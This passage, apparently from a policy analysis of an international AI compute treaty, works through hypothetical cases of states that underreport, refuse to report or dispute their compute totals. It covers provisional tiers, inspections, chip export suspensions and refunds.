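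A paid $4.5 million less over the eighteen months than an upper-tier member would have. The rule does not require A to pay the difference. The other members have a reasonable claim to the money, since they covered the shortfall. But collecting it would penalise A for finding out how many chips it had, and other governments might decide they were better off not counting theirs.

The training runs that A's developers have completed also remain valid. The duty to preserve records applies in both provisional tiers, so inspectors can examine the logs of the largest runs and ask what happened to the models.

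A government could pretend to be in A's position to gain time. The offer of help partly guards against this, because a government hiding its total would have good reason to keep visiting statisticians out. The independent experts would consider a refusal of help among other factors, though it would not prove bad faith.

### State B refuses to report

State B licenses every data centre on its territory and knows its exact total compute. It will not disclose the figure even in confidence, because it believes its rivals would learn how little compute its armed forces have. The experts find that it has refused to cooperate. It enters the upper tier in September 2030, and exporters suspend large chip deliveries in March 2031. When the body renews the tier in September 2031, B also becomes subject to full inspections. It refuses to admit the inspectors for a few more months, then lets them in.

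B returns to the lower tier on the day inspectors verify its 70,000 H100-equivalents, and chip deliveries resume immediately. B does not get back the extra $4.5 million it paid, because it could have avoided the charge at any time by supplying a figure it already had.

B could fairly object that it has had to meet the obligations of a tier in which it never belonged. The best defence is that the treaty stated in advance what would happen if a state withheld its figure. That defence would be much weaker if the technical body had not offered to keep the figure confidential, or if earlier leaks had made the offer worthless.

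The treaty cannot compensate B for the year without large deliveries, during which the world's compute would have grown 2.6 times at the recent rate. It also cannot make the inspectors forget what they learned. The suspension is the most dangerous part of the rule, because an exporting country could use it against a commercial rival. For that reason, independent experts decide whether a state has refused, and the suspension ends automatically once the figure is verified.

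### State C disputes the figures for foreign-owned data centres

Inspectors have already verified 60,000 H100-equivalents in State C's domestically owned data centres. A foreign cloud company owns several more data centres in C but will not give its figures to C or the technical body. C estimates from electricity records that these centres hold 25,000 H100-equivalents, while the technical body's median estimate is 60,000, with a 90% range from 30,000 to 120,000.

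The two sides therefore disagree about whether C has 85,000 or 120,000 in total. If the body's range is log-normal, C has about an 83% chance of being above the threshold, so it enters the upper tier even though it has cooperated. Only the figure for the foreign-owned sites remains in dispute, so C does not have to prove the other 60,000 again.

Inspectors eventually find 35,000 H100-equivalents at the disputed sites. This is more than C estimated, but C was right that it belonged in the lower tier. It returns to that tier and gets its $4.5 million back with interest. Any breaches recorded because C missed a provisional duty are also deleted. C's developers cannot recover the time they spent waiting to start large training runs, and officials still know about the plans that C had to disclose.

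In this case the unwelcome default put pressure on the wrong party, because C bore the duties while the company had the information. A better rule would let the technical body demand the figure from the company's home state, if that state was a member. If the home state refused, the rule could require it to pay for C's refund, and exporters could suspend deliveries to the company instead of to C.

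The refund also depends on the assumption that C's compute did not grow. If C had 95,000 H100-equivalents in September 2030 and grew at the world's rate, it would have crossed the threshold after about three weeks. It would then have belonged in the upper tier for almost the whole period, and its refund before interest would be about $160,000 instead of $4.5 million. To calculate the right amount, inspectors would need records of when the chips arrived as well as a count of them.
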